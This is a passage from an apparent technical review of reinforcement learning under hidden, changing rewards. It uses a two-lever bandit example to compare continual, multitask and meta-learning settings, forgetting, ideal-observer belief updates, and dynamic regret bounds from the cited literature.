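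The same checks work on artificial agents. Suppose an agent has learned that the levers swap payouts every 50 pulls, and a test block lasts 60. If the agent relies only on counting, it changes levers ten pulls early and loses an average of 10 × 0.6 = 6 in reward. An agent that relies only on rewards is unaffected. Experimenters can also leave out a switch and see whether the agent changes levers anyway.

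Varying the block length during training discourages anticipation but doesn't eliminate it. If blocks last 40 to 60 pulls, an agent can still learn that no switch follows any of the first 39 pulls and that a switch becomes increasingly likely after that. Only a constant switch probability per pull stops the agent from using the time since the last switch to predict the next one, but it produces many very short blocks, which give the agent little time to recover.

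### One hidden draw per episode

In many tasks, the environment resets after each episode. In a reward-mixing Markov decision process, the environment draws one of several reward functions at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The transitions stay the same across episodes. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web service whose users have different tastes. The agent sees when a new episode starts but not which reward function applies. Khetarpal and colleagues classify such problems separately from passive change because each draw comes from the same distribution. This is also the usual setting for meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to learn new ones faster.

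No agent can do better than guess on the first action of an episode. After that, earlier rewards in the episode help to predict later ones. To use them, the agent has to learn how rewards go together, and averages don't contain this information. Suppose the two-lever machine picks its mode by coin toss at the start of each episode. Both levers then pay 0.5 on average, which suggests that the choice makes no difference. But two pulls of the left lever in the same episode both pay with probability

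½(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34,

whereas independent pulls would both pay with probability 0.5² = 0.25. The excess is 0.09, and its square root, 0.3, is how far each mode lies from the average. The left lever's payout probabilities must therefore be 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. For one pull of each lever, the same calculation gives ½(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) − 0.25 = −0.09. The minus sign shows that the right lever is bad when the left one is good.

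Kwon and colleagues extend this method to problems with many states and two equally likely reward functions. Some pairs of states never occur in the same episode, so the agent cannot measure how their rewards are related, but they show that it can still find a nearly optimal policy. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows with S²A², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

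If all episodes have the same length and the agent doesn't see where they end, the problem becomes a fixed-period schedule with a random choice of mode. The agent can then predict when a switch may happen, but not what the new mode will be.

### Slow drift

Rewards can also change gradually. Bohne, Petrulionyte and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization*, modify CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the pole's angle is within an interval. During training, this interval moves steadily from between −12 and 3.4 degrees to between −3.4 and 12 degrees.

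When rewards drift, there is no switch from which to count recovery time, so the measure is lag, or how far the agent trails behind the current rewards. The value estimate from the first section, with a step size of 0.1, trails a steadily rising payout by 1/0.1 = 10 steps, however fast the payout rises. A larger step size shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier. Bohne and colleagues' method, which averages its recent updates, has a similar trade-off, because a longer averaging window reduces noise but can make the agent slower to follow the change. An agent that learned the trend could extrapolate it and have no lag.

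An agent that balances the pole well enough never has to adapt in Bohne and colleagues' design, although they write that the design makes adaptation essential. Angles within 3.4 degrees of upright earn the reward throughout the drift. Their own method's final scores ranged from 5 to 500 across ten runs, with an average of 232. An agent that scores 5 has hardly learned to balance, so we can't infer from a low average how well the agents tracked the drift.

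### Switches that depend on the agent

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, give a simple example of active change. A robot does a job once a day and receives a reward of 10 if it runs or 8 if it walks, but running wears out its motors and slightly lowers the reward for both options on later days. To do well, the agent has to learn that it causes this decline. If it treats the decline as an outside event, it will run every day, because running always gives the higher reward that day, and make the damage worse. If each run lowered all later rewards by 1 per cent, a robot that always ran would have a higher total than one that always walked for the first 47 days, and a lower total from then on.

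A schedule is active if the experimenter waits for the agent to master one mode before switching to the next. *Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure* describes a test for people with autism that has the same payouts as the two-lever machine. The better option changes without warning once a participant has chosen it on 8 of 10 consecutive trials. Testing stops if a participant fails to do this within 50 trials, so the slowest learners never face the switch and are missing from any average of errors made after it.

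If each switch depends on performance, better agents face more switches. Suppose the levers trade payouts whenever the agent has chosen the better one ten times in a row. Agents A and B both take five pulls to leave the wrong lever, but A then stays on the better one, while B chooses it only 70 per cent of the time. A triggers a switch every 15 pulls and B about every 120, so over 1,200 pulls A faces 80 switches and B about 10. Both earn about 0.60 per pull. In fixed blocks of 50 pulls, A would earn 0.74 and B 0.58. A's extra switches lower its score under the performance rule, so raw scores are not comparable.

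A fixed schedule can bias a comparison against the faster learner just after the switch, as *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* shows. The paper compares a classical agent with a hybrid agent that uses a simulated quantum search to find rewarded paths faster. In one version of the experiment, the rewarded path changes after 100 episodes. By then the hybrid agent has learned the old path more strongly, and its success rate just after the change is only about a tenth of the classical agent's. It overtakes the classical agent after roughly 60 more episodes. In another version, the path changes once an agent has succeeded in four of its last five attempts, so both agents have reached a similar level but with different amounts of practice. The first version is better for comparing success after equal training, and the second for comparing how long agents take to reach a given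 level.

Change is hybrid when other agents are learning at the same time. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, use the example of a predator whose prey can change how it escapes. The prey may change in response to the predator or independently, and either gradually or all at once. A predator that adapts well can cause changes that it must then adapt to. Comparing two predators is easier if both face the same recorded sequence of prey strategies, but this removes the active changes, which are the ones the predator causes.

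### Block length and recovery time

Even on a passive schedule, an agent's score depends on how block length compares with recovery time. Suppose an agent needs 50,000 steps to relearn after each switch, and its performance climbs steadily from zero to its full level over that time. In blocks of 250,000 steps, it spends 20 per cent of its time recovering and averages 90 per cent of its full level. In blocks of 50,000 steps, the next switch comes just as it recovers, so it averages only 50 per cent, although it learns at the same speed in both cases.

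Block length can also decide which agent looks better. A second agent might recover in 10,000 steps but reach only 80 per cent of the first agent's level. It would average 78 per cent in the long blocks, compared with the first agent's 90, and 72 per cent in the short ones, compared with 50. The ranking reverses at a block length of about 105,000 steps, which an experiment with a single block length would not reveal.

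When block lengths are random, some blocks can be much shorter than the average. If the switch probability is constant and blocks average 250,000 steps, 18 per cent of them end before the first agent has had its 50,000 steps.

### Old modes and new modes

A switch can bring back an earlier mode or introduce one the agent has not seen. If two modes alternate, every switch after the first brings back an earlier one. The agent has no stored policy for a new mode, so remembering particular modes helps only when one of them comes back.

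Alternating between two modes also makes the task easier because an agent that detects a switch knows which mode is now active. If instead one of five levers is good and the good one changes at random, the agent can infer from a run of unrewarded pulls that it should leave its lever, but not which of the other four to choose.

General knowledge can still help with a new mode. An agent that has met many versions of the five-lever machine may have learned that exactly one lever is good, and so stop searching once it finds that lever. To separate this from memory of particular modes, experimenters can hold back some reward functions during training and introduce them later, mixed in with returns of familiar ones. If the agent recovers quickly only when familiar functions return, that suggests memory. If it also recovers quickly when new ones appear, that suggests a more general ability to adapt.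 The new functions have to be about as hard as the old ones, and both kinds of switch have to occur at similar points in training, since a network may become less able to learn as training continues.

The value of forgetting also depends on whether old modes return. In the quantum experiment, the two paths share no rewarded action sequence, and the first path never returns. With the weakest forgetting the researchers tested, the hybrid agent took 35 episodes to learn the first path and 101 to learn the second. With forgetting five times as strong, it took 50 and 63, fewer in total. If the first path had later returned, the agent that forgot faster would have had more to relearn.

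## One task with a hidden part, or many tasks

An experimenter who alternates two reward functions can describe the experiment as one task with a hidden mode, or as two tasks that the agent learns in turn. The rewards are the same either way, but researchers who think in terms of many tasks tend to make different choices about what the agent sees, how it trains and how they score it, and those choices change the problem.

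### Three choices

The choices are whether the agent sees a task label, whether it can revisit every task at will during training, and whether its score covers the current task or all tasks. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compare the resulting problems in a table of formulas. In words, it looks like this:

| Setting | Task label | Order of tasks in training | What the score covers |
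|---|---|---|---|
| HM-MDP | hidden | the next mode depends on the current one | modes as they occur |
| Task-agnostic continual learning | hidden | each task lasts a fixed time and never returns | all tasks |
| Task-aware continual learning | visible | each task lasts a fixed time and never returns | all tasks |
| Multitask learning | visible | independent draws, with every task available as often as needed | all tasks |
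| Meta-learning | hidden | independent draws | new tasks held back from training |

When the agent is given a task label, its policy is π(a | s, m), where s is the visible state and m is the task. Without the label, it has to choose each action based on all the states, actions and rewards so far.

Caccia and colleagues use "current return" for an agent's performance on the task it is learning and "global return" for its average performance over all tasks. To measure global return, experimenters pause training and test the agent on each task.

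By these definitions, task-agnostic continual learning is a special case of an HM-MDP in which old modes never return, but the agent's score still includes its performance on them. The two-lever machine is an HM-MDP but not a task-agnostic continual learning problem, because its modes recur.

*Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same words differently, calling a problem task-aware if the agent knows when the task changes. If the two-lever machine rang a bell at every switch without showing the new mode, the problem would be task-aware by that definition, but the agent would still lack the label that Caccia and colleagues have in mind. The difference matters only when there are more than two modes, as on the five-lever machine.

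The meaning of "multitask" also varies. In a common formulation that Khetarpal and colleagues describe, the agent faces the tasks one after another and does not control their order. We therefore can't tell from a setting's name alone which choices the researchers made.

### The choices on two levers

With the lamp uncovered, an agent needs only two stored answers, one per mode, and has nothing to infer.

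If the lamp is covered and blocks last 1,000 pulls, an agent that forgets the old mode but relearns within a few dozen pulls has a current return close to 0.8 for most of each block. If we freeze its weights at the end of a mode 1 block, it keeps pulling left in both modes, so its global return is only 0.5.

An agent that infers the mode can do well on both scores. One example is the simple agent that changes levers after three unrewarded pulls in a row. With its rule frozen and the mode held fixed, it spends 97 per cent of its pulls on the better lever and earns 0.78 in either mode.

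That result depends on how we run the test. We can freeze the agent's weights, but its memory has to keep working, and it has to keep seeing its rewards. The test also has to be long enough, because a short one can make an agent that adapts well look like one that has forgotten. With one pull, an agent without a label can only guess, and it averages 0.5. Over ten pulls, the best possible average is 0.72.

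### The 3RL experiments

Neural networks that learn tasks in sequence often lose their ability to do the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An agent with task labels can memorise a solution for each task, while an agent without them has to learn how to adapt. Caccia and colleagues predicted that agents without labels would do better when data were scarce or when tasks were numerous and complex, and that learning the tasks in sequence would increase this advantage.

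The 3RL (replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning) agent combines a recurrent network with a replay buffer. It uses the network's internal state as an extra input when choosing actions and estimating their value. The buffer keeps experience from earlier tasks, and the agent trains on a mixture of old and new experience.

Replay alone would fail on a hidden reward switch, because mixing experience from both modes makes the two levers look equally good. A recurrent network can do better because it trains on stored sequences, so it can learn which rewards occur together.

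Replay also leaves a smaller share of each training batch for the current task as tasks accumulate. By the twentieth task, an even mixture would give the current task only 5 per cent, so Caccia and colleagues reserved at least 20 per cent for it in some versions. They did this by keeping current and old data in separate buffers, so the training program used information about when the task changed even though the agent received no label. They note that favouring recent data would have a similar effect without that information.

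**The quadratic task.** The first experiment is a pure case of changing rewards. The agent moves a point through a space with d dimensions, by at most 1 in each dimension per step. Its reward at position s is

r(s) = sᵀAs + b·s + c.

Each task has its own A, b and c, chosen so that every task's reward has a single peak of the same height. Movement works the same way in all tasks, so the agent can identify the task only from its rewards. Caccia and colleagues varied the number of tasks from 2 to 256, the number of dimensions from 2 to 32 and the training time from 2,000 to about a million steps. They ran more than 80,000 trials with randomly chosen settings for the learning algorithms.

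3RL ranked above plain replay and replay with a task label when training was short, and its ranking improved as the number of dimensions rose. Contrary to the prediction, its advantage didn't depend on the number of tasks. In high dimensions it outranked its multitask counterpart, the same recurrent agent trained on all tasks together.

These rankings come from the middle half of the runs, so they mainly show which methods tolerate imperfect tuning. No method stood out among the best 10 per cent of runs with sequential training. Caccia and colleagues also standardised the scores within each condition, so the results show how the methods ranked but not how well any of them solved the task.

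**The robot tasks.** The second experiment used Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for, grasps, places or pushes objects. One sequence, CW10, had ten tasks with a million steps each. Another, MW20, had twenty tasks with half a million steps each. The comparison agents included:

- fine-tuning, which learns each task with no protection against forgetting;
- replay without a label;
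- replay with a label, or with a separate output layer for each task;
- multitask versions, which train on all tasks together;
- independent models, one per task.

Over eight runs per method, 3RL had a higher global success rate than every other agent that learned the tasks in sequence, including those with labels. On MW20, it matched both its multitask counterpart and the multitask agents that had labels. Caccia and colleagues believed no method had done this before.

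Adding the recurrent network lowered performance by 8.2 per cent on average when the CW10 tasks were trained separately, so it didn't simply make each task easier. The proposed explanation is that it reduces gradient conflict, in which different tasks push the same weights in different directions. Across the methods, those with more conflict tended to have lower success, with a correlation of −0.75. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since something else could cause both.

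The multitask score that 3RL matched was also a weak baseline. Independent models did better, and on CW10 the agents that learned in sequence mastered only four of the ten tasks. Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that the robot tasks are fairly easy to tell apart. The tasks differ in their objects as well as their rewards, so an agent can identify a task partly from what it sees and how things move. The quadratic task is better evidence about hidden rewards, but it is much simpler.

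### Later tests of replay

3RL used networks that are small by current standards, and later experiments with other algorithms support only part of its method. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four different angles, with 500,000 steps per angle. PPO lost the first skill soon after the task changed, but soft actor-critic, the algorithm underlying 3RL, kept it until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer held a million steps, so it began to forget only after newer data had started to replace the old.

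When Nolle and colleagues instead drew a task at random for each episode, all the algorithms they tested succeeded about as often as when trained on each task separately. So the networks could represent all four skills, and the order of training caused the forgetting. A larger buffer doesn't always prevent forgetting, however, and in the robot simulations of *CRoSS* (2026) it only delayed the loss of old skills.

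*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) uses stored experience differently. Its agent learns a model of the environment and, while training on a new task, uses the model to simulate attempts at each earlier one. It then imitates the best quarter of those attempts. The agent passed all four tasks in a sequence in all three runs, whereas plain replay never did. It receives no task labels, but its training program keeps a separate set of starting points for each earlier task. Like 3RL's two buffers, this requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins, which a hidden reward switch conceals.

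### Is multitask performance an upper bound?

Researchers often treat a multitask agent's score as the upper limit for an agent that learns the same tasks in sequence. Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, point out that the limit holds on several benchmarks but has no rigorous justification. A few tasks might interfere with the rest, and an agent that trains on everything at once cannot avoid them. In their experiments on learning image representations without labelled data, learning tasks in sequence often beat learning them together.

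*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) proves that multitask training gives the best continual learner if a single setting of the weights is best for every task at once. The two-lever machine meets this condition when its lamp is uncovered. Covering the lamp breaks the condition for an agent without memory, because always pulling left is best in mode 1 and worst in mode 2. This agent scores 0.5 when trained on both modes together, but nearly 0.8 in long blocks when it relearns after each switch. So even where a multitask score limits global return, it need not limit current return.

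Recent results from large models show how much the gap between sequential and multitask training depends on the setup. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained some models on one task after another, with no protection against forgetting, and others on all tasks together. On three sets of tasks, final success was 81.2 per cent for sequential training against 85.8 for multitask training, 93.2 against 95.7, and 89.8 against 90.5. Where the gap was largest, doubling the training on the weakest task closed it, so the multitask score was a limit only for a given amount of training.

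This doesn't carry over to small networks. When Hu and colleagues replaced the large model with one of 12 million parameters that started at a similar level, success after sequential training was only 13.1 per cent. Their agents also read an instruction specifying the task, so they never had to infer a hidden reward function. *CGL* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces. Its results also come close to joint training, and slightly exceed it with one ordering of the tasks.

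But large models can forget too. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on five kinds of visual reasoning problem in sequence. With one standard algorithm, its accuracy averaged 70 per cent when they tested each task straight after training on it, and 56 per cent when they tested all five at the end. The first figure corresponds to current return, which doesn't show the forgetting on its own, and the second to global return.

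### Adaptation as the skill to learn

Meta-learning, a third way to describe many reward functions, treats them as practice for adapting to new ones. A well-known version is RL², an approach that *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) traces to two groups working in 2016. In RL², a hidden variable determines the task and stays fixed for a long interaction made up of multiple episodes. The agent is a recurrent network that keeps its memory between those episodes.

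On the two-lever machine, this training has two loops. In the inner loop, the experimenter secretly picks a mode and lets the agent pull, say, a hundred times. During these pulls, the agent can adapt only through its memory. In the outer loop, the experimenter clears the memory, picks a mode again and gradually adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward per hundred pulls. The best weights make the memory work like a belief about the mode. After training, the agent can adapt with its weights frozen.

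*VariBAD* (2019) tests how close such an agent can come to the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most reward on average given the information available at the start. In a small grid with a hidden goal, its agent came close to that policy, and from the third attempt on it did as well as an agent given the goal's location. The method needs a distribution of training tasks that resembles the tasks the agent will face later.

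Researchers test such agents on tasks held back from training. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) draws its training tasks from a million possibilities and uses 256 others for the final test. The agent sees its previous action and reward but is never told which task it is doing. In one test, a key and a door are hidden in an 8 × 8 room. The agent gets repeated attempts of at most 50 actions each and keeps its memory between them.

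An agent that has trained only on fixed tasks can still be slow to adapt after a hidden reward switch. Suppose it has learned to weigh all evidence equally, which is correct if the mode never changes. After 100 pulls of the left lever in mode 1, it has seen about 80 payouts and 20 failures. If the mode then switches, it needs about 100 more pulls for the failures to catch up with the payouts before it changes levers. An agent that knows the switch probability needs at most three pulls. Meta-learning can produce this faster response only if the mode also changes within the training interactions, so that the network can learn how quickly evidence goes out of date.

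### When the goal is visible

Greater variety in training doesn't always help an agent that keeps learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using Banyan, a grid world in which an agent combines objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the goal, but not the recipe. It earns 1 for making the goal object and loses 1 for a combination that uses up something it needs. The rules for combining objects never change.

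The agent trained on ten collections of tasks in turn. Seth and colleagues varied the diversity of each collection by changing n, the number of room layouts and the number of recipe structures. To measure transfer, they subtracted the success rate at the end of one collection from the rate at the start of the next. As n increased, this gap shrank towards zero, so the agent performed about as well at the start of each collection as it had at the end of the previous one.

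Yet the most varied training didn't give the best final results. With n = 16, success at the end of a collection rose from 0.69 on the first collection to 0.94 on the tenth. With n = 256, it was 0.79 on the third and 0.81 on the tenth. Meanwhile, success on the first collection rose from 0.77 to 0.93 by the end of training, even though the agent never practised it again. Seth and colleagues infer that the network kept improving at what the collections had in common but stopped learning what was specific to each new one. Adding replay, enlarging the network or replacing the recurrent network with a transformer didn't remove the plateau, and a physics-based environment produced the same pattern. The main result rests on three runs per condition.

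Banyan contrasts with hidden reward switching because its agent never has to work out its current goal. When n is large, the agent's success barely drops at a change. This shows that its skills transfer, but an experimenter who saw only the flat curve could mistake it for evidence that the agent detects changes quickly.

### Why researchers choose one description or the other

The multitask description is useful when an agent must keep all its skills. For example, a household robot that learns to load a dishwasher should still be able to open a door. Global return directly measures how well the agent performs across all tasks, and joint training shows whether the network has enough capacity for all the skills. Nolle and colleagues note that joint training is often impossible because the designer must know the future tasks.

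A visible task label removes much of the difficulty for an agent whose rewards change without warning. A score over all tasks can also penalise the agent for losing a skill it no longer needs. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of someone who learns tennis when young and plays badly years later for lack of practice. They doubt that a continual learner must do well on every task it has seen. This is a good reason to follow Tang and colleagues in scoring an agent by its average reward over its lifetime, which accounts for the reward lost while it adjusts to each change. But this score doesn't show whether the agent remembered an old mode or learned it again.

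Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Markov decision processes, the focus on optimal policies, expected total reward and episodic benchmarks are all poorly suited to agents that keep learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats the usual multitask problem as a special case of continual learning, which it defines as a setting where the best agents never stop searching for better behaviour. Whether an agent has stopped searching depends on how we describe it. On the two-lever machine, we can say that an agent with a belief searches forever, since it keeps changing between "always pull left" and "always pull right". We can also say that it has stopped searching, because it has settled on a single rule for choosing a lever from its history.

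## The fastest adaptation that is possible

The win-stay, lose-go agent reacts as soon as a pull fails, but it loses reward by reacting so fast. A more useful benchmark is an ideal observer, which is given both modes and the switch probability and changes levers as soon as the other lever is more likely to be the better one, based on the pulls so far. On the two-lever machine, no agent that has to infer the mode can earn more on average.

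### When failures justify a change of lever

The belief update from the first section is easier to follow in odds. Let s be the switch probability, and let q′ be the observer's belief, after allowing for a possible switch, that the lever it is about to pull is now the worse one. A failure is four times as likely if that is true, so the belief after a failed pull, q⁺, has four times the odds:

q⁺ / (1 − q⁺) = 4 × q′ / (1 − q′).

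A payout divides the odds by 4. During a long run of payouts, that fall and the allowance for a switch balance, and with s = 0.02 the belief before each pull settles at about 0.026. One failure then raises the odds from 0.027 to 0.109, which is a belief of about 0.10. Further failures raise it as follows:

| Failures in a row | Belief in the other mode, s = 0.02 | Belief in the other mode, s = 0.002 |
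|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 4 | already changed levers | 0.46 |
| 5 | already changed levers | 0.77 |

With a switch probability of 0.02, the third straight failure justifies changing levers. With 0.002, it takes five. Each further tenfold fall in the switch probability adds only one or two failures, because every failure multiplies the odds of a switch by 4. If the levers gave rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each failure would be weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by only 1.5, and the observer would need six in a row at a switch probability of 0.02.

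The observer switches levers after fewer failures when it is less certain which lever is better. Just after it has changed levers at s = 0.02, it still assigns a probability of 0.33 to the old lever being better, so a single failure makes it switch back.

We can see what patience is worth by comparing two simple agents, one that changes levers after three failures in a row and one that waits for five:

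| Rule | Average pulls to leave the worse lever | Reward per pull, s = 0.02 | Reward per pull, s = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures | 4.8 | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Five failures | 10.3 | 0.708 | 0.787 |

The five-failure agent takes more than twice as long to leave a bad lever, but it earns more when switches are rare. On the better lever, three failures in a row happen by chance about once every 155 pulls, or roughly three times in an average block of 500. Five in a row happen about once every 3,900 pulls.

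An agent that expects stability should therefore adapt more slowly, so slow adaptation is not by itself a defect. An agent trained where switches are rare may seem too slow in a test where they are common, even though its behaviour was right for its training environment.

### A lever that reveals nothing

On the two-lever machine, every pull gives information about the mode. In a variant of this machine, only one lever changes. The changing lever pays with probability 0.8 in mode 1 and 0.2 in mode 2, while the steady lever always pays with probability 0.5. The switch probability is still 0.02. An informed agent pulls the changing lever in mode 1 and the steady lever in mode 2, and earns an average of ½(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.65 per pull.

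A payout on the steady lever is equally likely in both modes, so it leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Only the allowance for a switch moves the belief. If b is the probability of mode 1, then on the steady lever

b′ = 0.5 + 0.96(b − 0.5).

Suppose an agent leaves the changing lever after three failures, with b at 0.33. After fourteen pulls of the steady lever, b has risen to 0.40. With more pulls, b approaches 0.5 but never passes it, so an agent that always pulls the lever with the higher expected reward never goes back. It earns 0.5 per pull from then on, even though its belief is always correct.

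To escape, the agent has to probe, which means pulling the changing lever while it is probably the worse choice. At b = 0.40, a probe has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.44, which is 0.06 less than the steady lever's. If the probe is rewarded, b rises to 0.72 by the next pull, and the changing lever's expected reward is then 0.63, which is 0.13 more than the steady lever's. Since the probe is rewarded with probability 0.44, the average gain on the next pull is 0.44 × 0.13 ≈ 0.06. This offsets the expected loss from the probe, so any further gain on later pulls leaves the agent better off for having probed.

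A simple probing agent does fairly well, earning a reward of about 0.59 per pull. It leaves the changing lever after three straight failures, waits ten pulls and tries it once. If that try is rewarded, the agent stays until the next three straight failures. Otherwise it waits another ten pulls before trying again.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that the less an agent loses to this kind of exploration when nothing changes, the more it can lose when something does. Suppose the agent tries an inferior lever only N times in T pulls. The gaps between tries then last about T/N pulls, and the lever could become the best one for that long without the agent noticing. If the agent loses R in the unchanging game, there is a game with a temporary change in which it loses at least a constant times T/R. At least one of the two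 losses must therefore be of order √T or more.

This result implies that agents designed for fixed rewards can perform poorly when rewards change. The standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm, UCB-1, adds a bonus to the average reward of any lever it has rarely tried, then pulls the lever with the highest total. It tries a bad lever only about log T times in T pulls, so it can lose reward on the order of T/log T when a change is temporary.

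Garivier and Moulines also simulated three levers over 10,000 pulls. The third gave a reward with probability 0.4, except between pulls 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability was 0.9. UCB-1 detected the improvement quickly, because it had tried that lever so rarely that its estimate was still uncertain. When the probability fell back to 0.4, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the best lever, because the third lever's average still included the good period. An agent's speed after one switch therefore doesn't always predict its speed after the next.

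### Regret and its comparators

Dynamic regret, the total shortfall from the informed agent, is

D = Σₜ (μₜ* − μₜ(aₜ)).

Here μₜ* is the mean reward of the best lever at pull t, and μₜ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the lever the agent chose. Other kinds of regret replace the informed agent with a weaker comparator. The choice can change the verdict completely, as the three-failure agent shows. At s = 0.02, it earns about 7,380 over 10,000 pulls:

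| Comparator | Its reward over 10,000 pulls | Regret of the three-failure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed lever | 5,000 | −2,380 |
| Best rule that uses only the last pull | 6,730 | −650 |
| Best agent that must infer the mode | about 7,450 | about 70 |
| Informed agent | 8,000 | 620 |

A negative figure means that the agent beat the comparator. The agent looks very good compared with a fixed lever but mediocre compared with the informed agent, even though it could have avoided hardly any of its loss. The third comparator, the ideal observer, is the fairest standard for how well an agent adapts because it knows the modes and the switch probability but not the current mode.

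Part of the regret against the informed agent is unavoidable, and there is a short proof. Give an agent some extra help by telling it, before each pull, which mode was active at the previous pull. No older evidence can now improve its prediction. Its best choice is the lever that was better last time, which is wrong with probability 0.02 and then costs 0.6. Its expected loss is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 120.

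No agent without this help can do better than the ideal observer, which loses about 550. Roughly 430 of that loss therefore comes from having to infer the mode from unreliable payouts.

If switches keep coming at a constant rate, doubling the number of pulls doubles the minimum loss, so regret grows linearly. *Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the same argument for any number of modes, and calls a comparison with the informed agent "uninformative" for this reason. The argument requires unpredictable switches, so it doesn't apply when they come at fixed intervals that the agent can count.

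### When switches become rarer

Many theorems nevertheless guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero. This is possible because they assume that change becomes rarer as the run gets longer.

One family of guarantees counts the switches. The sliding-window method of Garivier and Moulines works like UCB-1 but uses only the last τ pulls. Leaving out constants and a small term, the number of times it pulls a bad lever is at most

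(T log τ)/τ + τN,

where N is the number of switches. The first term is the cost of trying every lever again as old results leave the window. The second is the cost of outdated results, which can mislead the agent for up to τ pulls after each switch. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise makes the regret grow as √(NT log T), but an agent needs to know T and N in advance to choose it.

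For 10,000 pulls, their formula gives a window of about 43 pulls with 200 switches and about 136 with 20. As with the ideal observer, adaptation should be slower when there are fewer switches. If N is a fixed fraction r of T, however, √(NT) becomes √r × T, and the regret is linear in T again.

Counting switches treats a tiny change in the rewards the same as a complete reversal. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) instead adds up the sizes of the changes. It takes the largest change in any lever's mean reward at each step and limits the total over the run to a budget V. Each switch on the two-lever machine adds 0.6 to this total. Gradual drift also counts, so this description covers more environments.

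With K levers, Besbes and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). An algorithm tuned to the budget achieves this up to a factor that depends logarithmically on K. We can see where the powers come from with two levers:

1. Divide the run into equal batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen lever pays with probability ½ + ε and the other with probability ½.
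2. To tell the levers apart, an agent needs about 1/ε² pulls. Make each batch about that long, so that the better lever is redrawn just as the agent could have identified it.
3. There are about ε²T batches, and each uses about ε of the budget. Hence V ≈ ε³T, which gives ε ≈ (V/T)^(1/3).
4. The agent loses an amount of order ε per pull, or εT = V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in total.

For a fixed budget and a long enough run, this is worse than the √T growth for a fixed number of switches, because an adversary can split the budget across many changes too small to notice in time, whereas a few large switches are easy to detect. If the budget grows in proportion to T, as it does on the two-lever machine, the formula again gives linear regret, as Besbes and colleagues note.

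None of these methods requires information about what the modes are or whether they recur. Their guarantees therefore apply widely, but they describe agents that relearn the rewards after every switch, so they don't establish how well an agent could do by remembering two modes.

### Learning the modes and the switching rule

Zhou and colleagues study an agent that starts without the modes' payouts or the switching probabilities, but knows how many modes there are. They measure its regret against the best agent that has to infer the mode. Against this comparator, regret can grow more slowly than time even when switches keep coming at a constant rate. The algorithm works in rounds:

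1. It pulls levers at random for a fixed number of steps.
2. From the random pulls in all rounds so far, it estimates the payouts and switching probabilities, using how results on three consecutive pulls go together.
3. It considers all models that fit the data well enough, and chooses the one that promises the highest reward.
4. It updates a belief with that model and follows the model's best policy, for a period that grows with the square root of the round number.

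Because the rounds grow longer, T pulls contain only about T^(2/3) rounds, and random pulls make up a shrinking share of the total. Zhou and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) × √(log T). They also show that when a belief is computed from a slightly wrong model, its error stays bounded instead of growing indefinitely.

The proof makes three assumptions about the environment. Each mode must have a positive probability of following every mode, including itself. The table of switching probabilities must be invertible, which excludes a machine that picks its mode by coin toss at every pull. No mode's list of average payouts may be a weighted sum of the other modes' lists. The two-lever machine meets all three conditions. A machine with two levers and three modes cannot meet the last one, because among three lists of two numbers, at least one is always a weighted sum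 of the others.

Zhou and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out step 3 for large problems. They also show that regret against this comparator must be at least of order √T in some environments, which leaves a gap between this lower bound and the upper bound. They attribute the gap to the separate random phases, which the algorithm needs because its estimation method cannot use data gathered by a policy that depends on the history.

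In the main simulation, with two levers and two modes, regret grew roughly as T^(2/3) for this algorithm and almost linearly for three others, including the sliding-window method. The test suited this algorithm unusually well because the modes persisted from one pull to the next with probabilities of only 1/3 and 1/4. A window of recent pulls therefore nearly always mixed both modes. A short window would do much better when blocks last 50 pulls.

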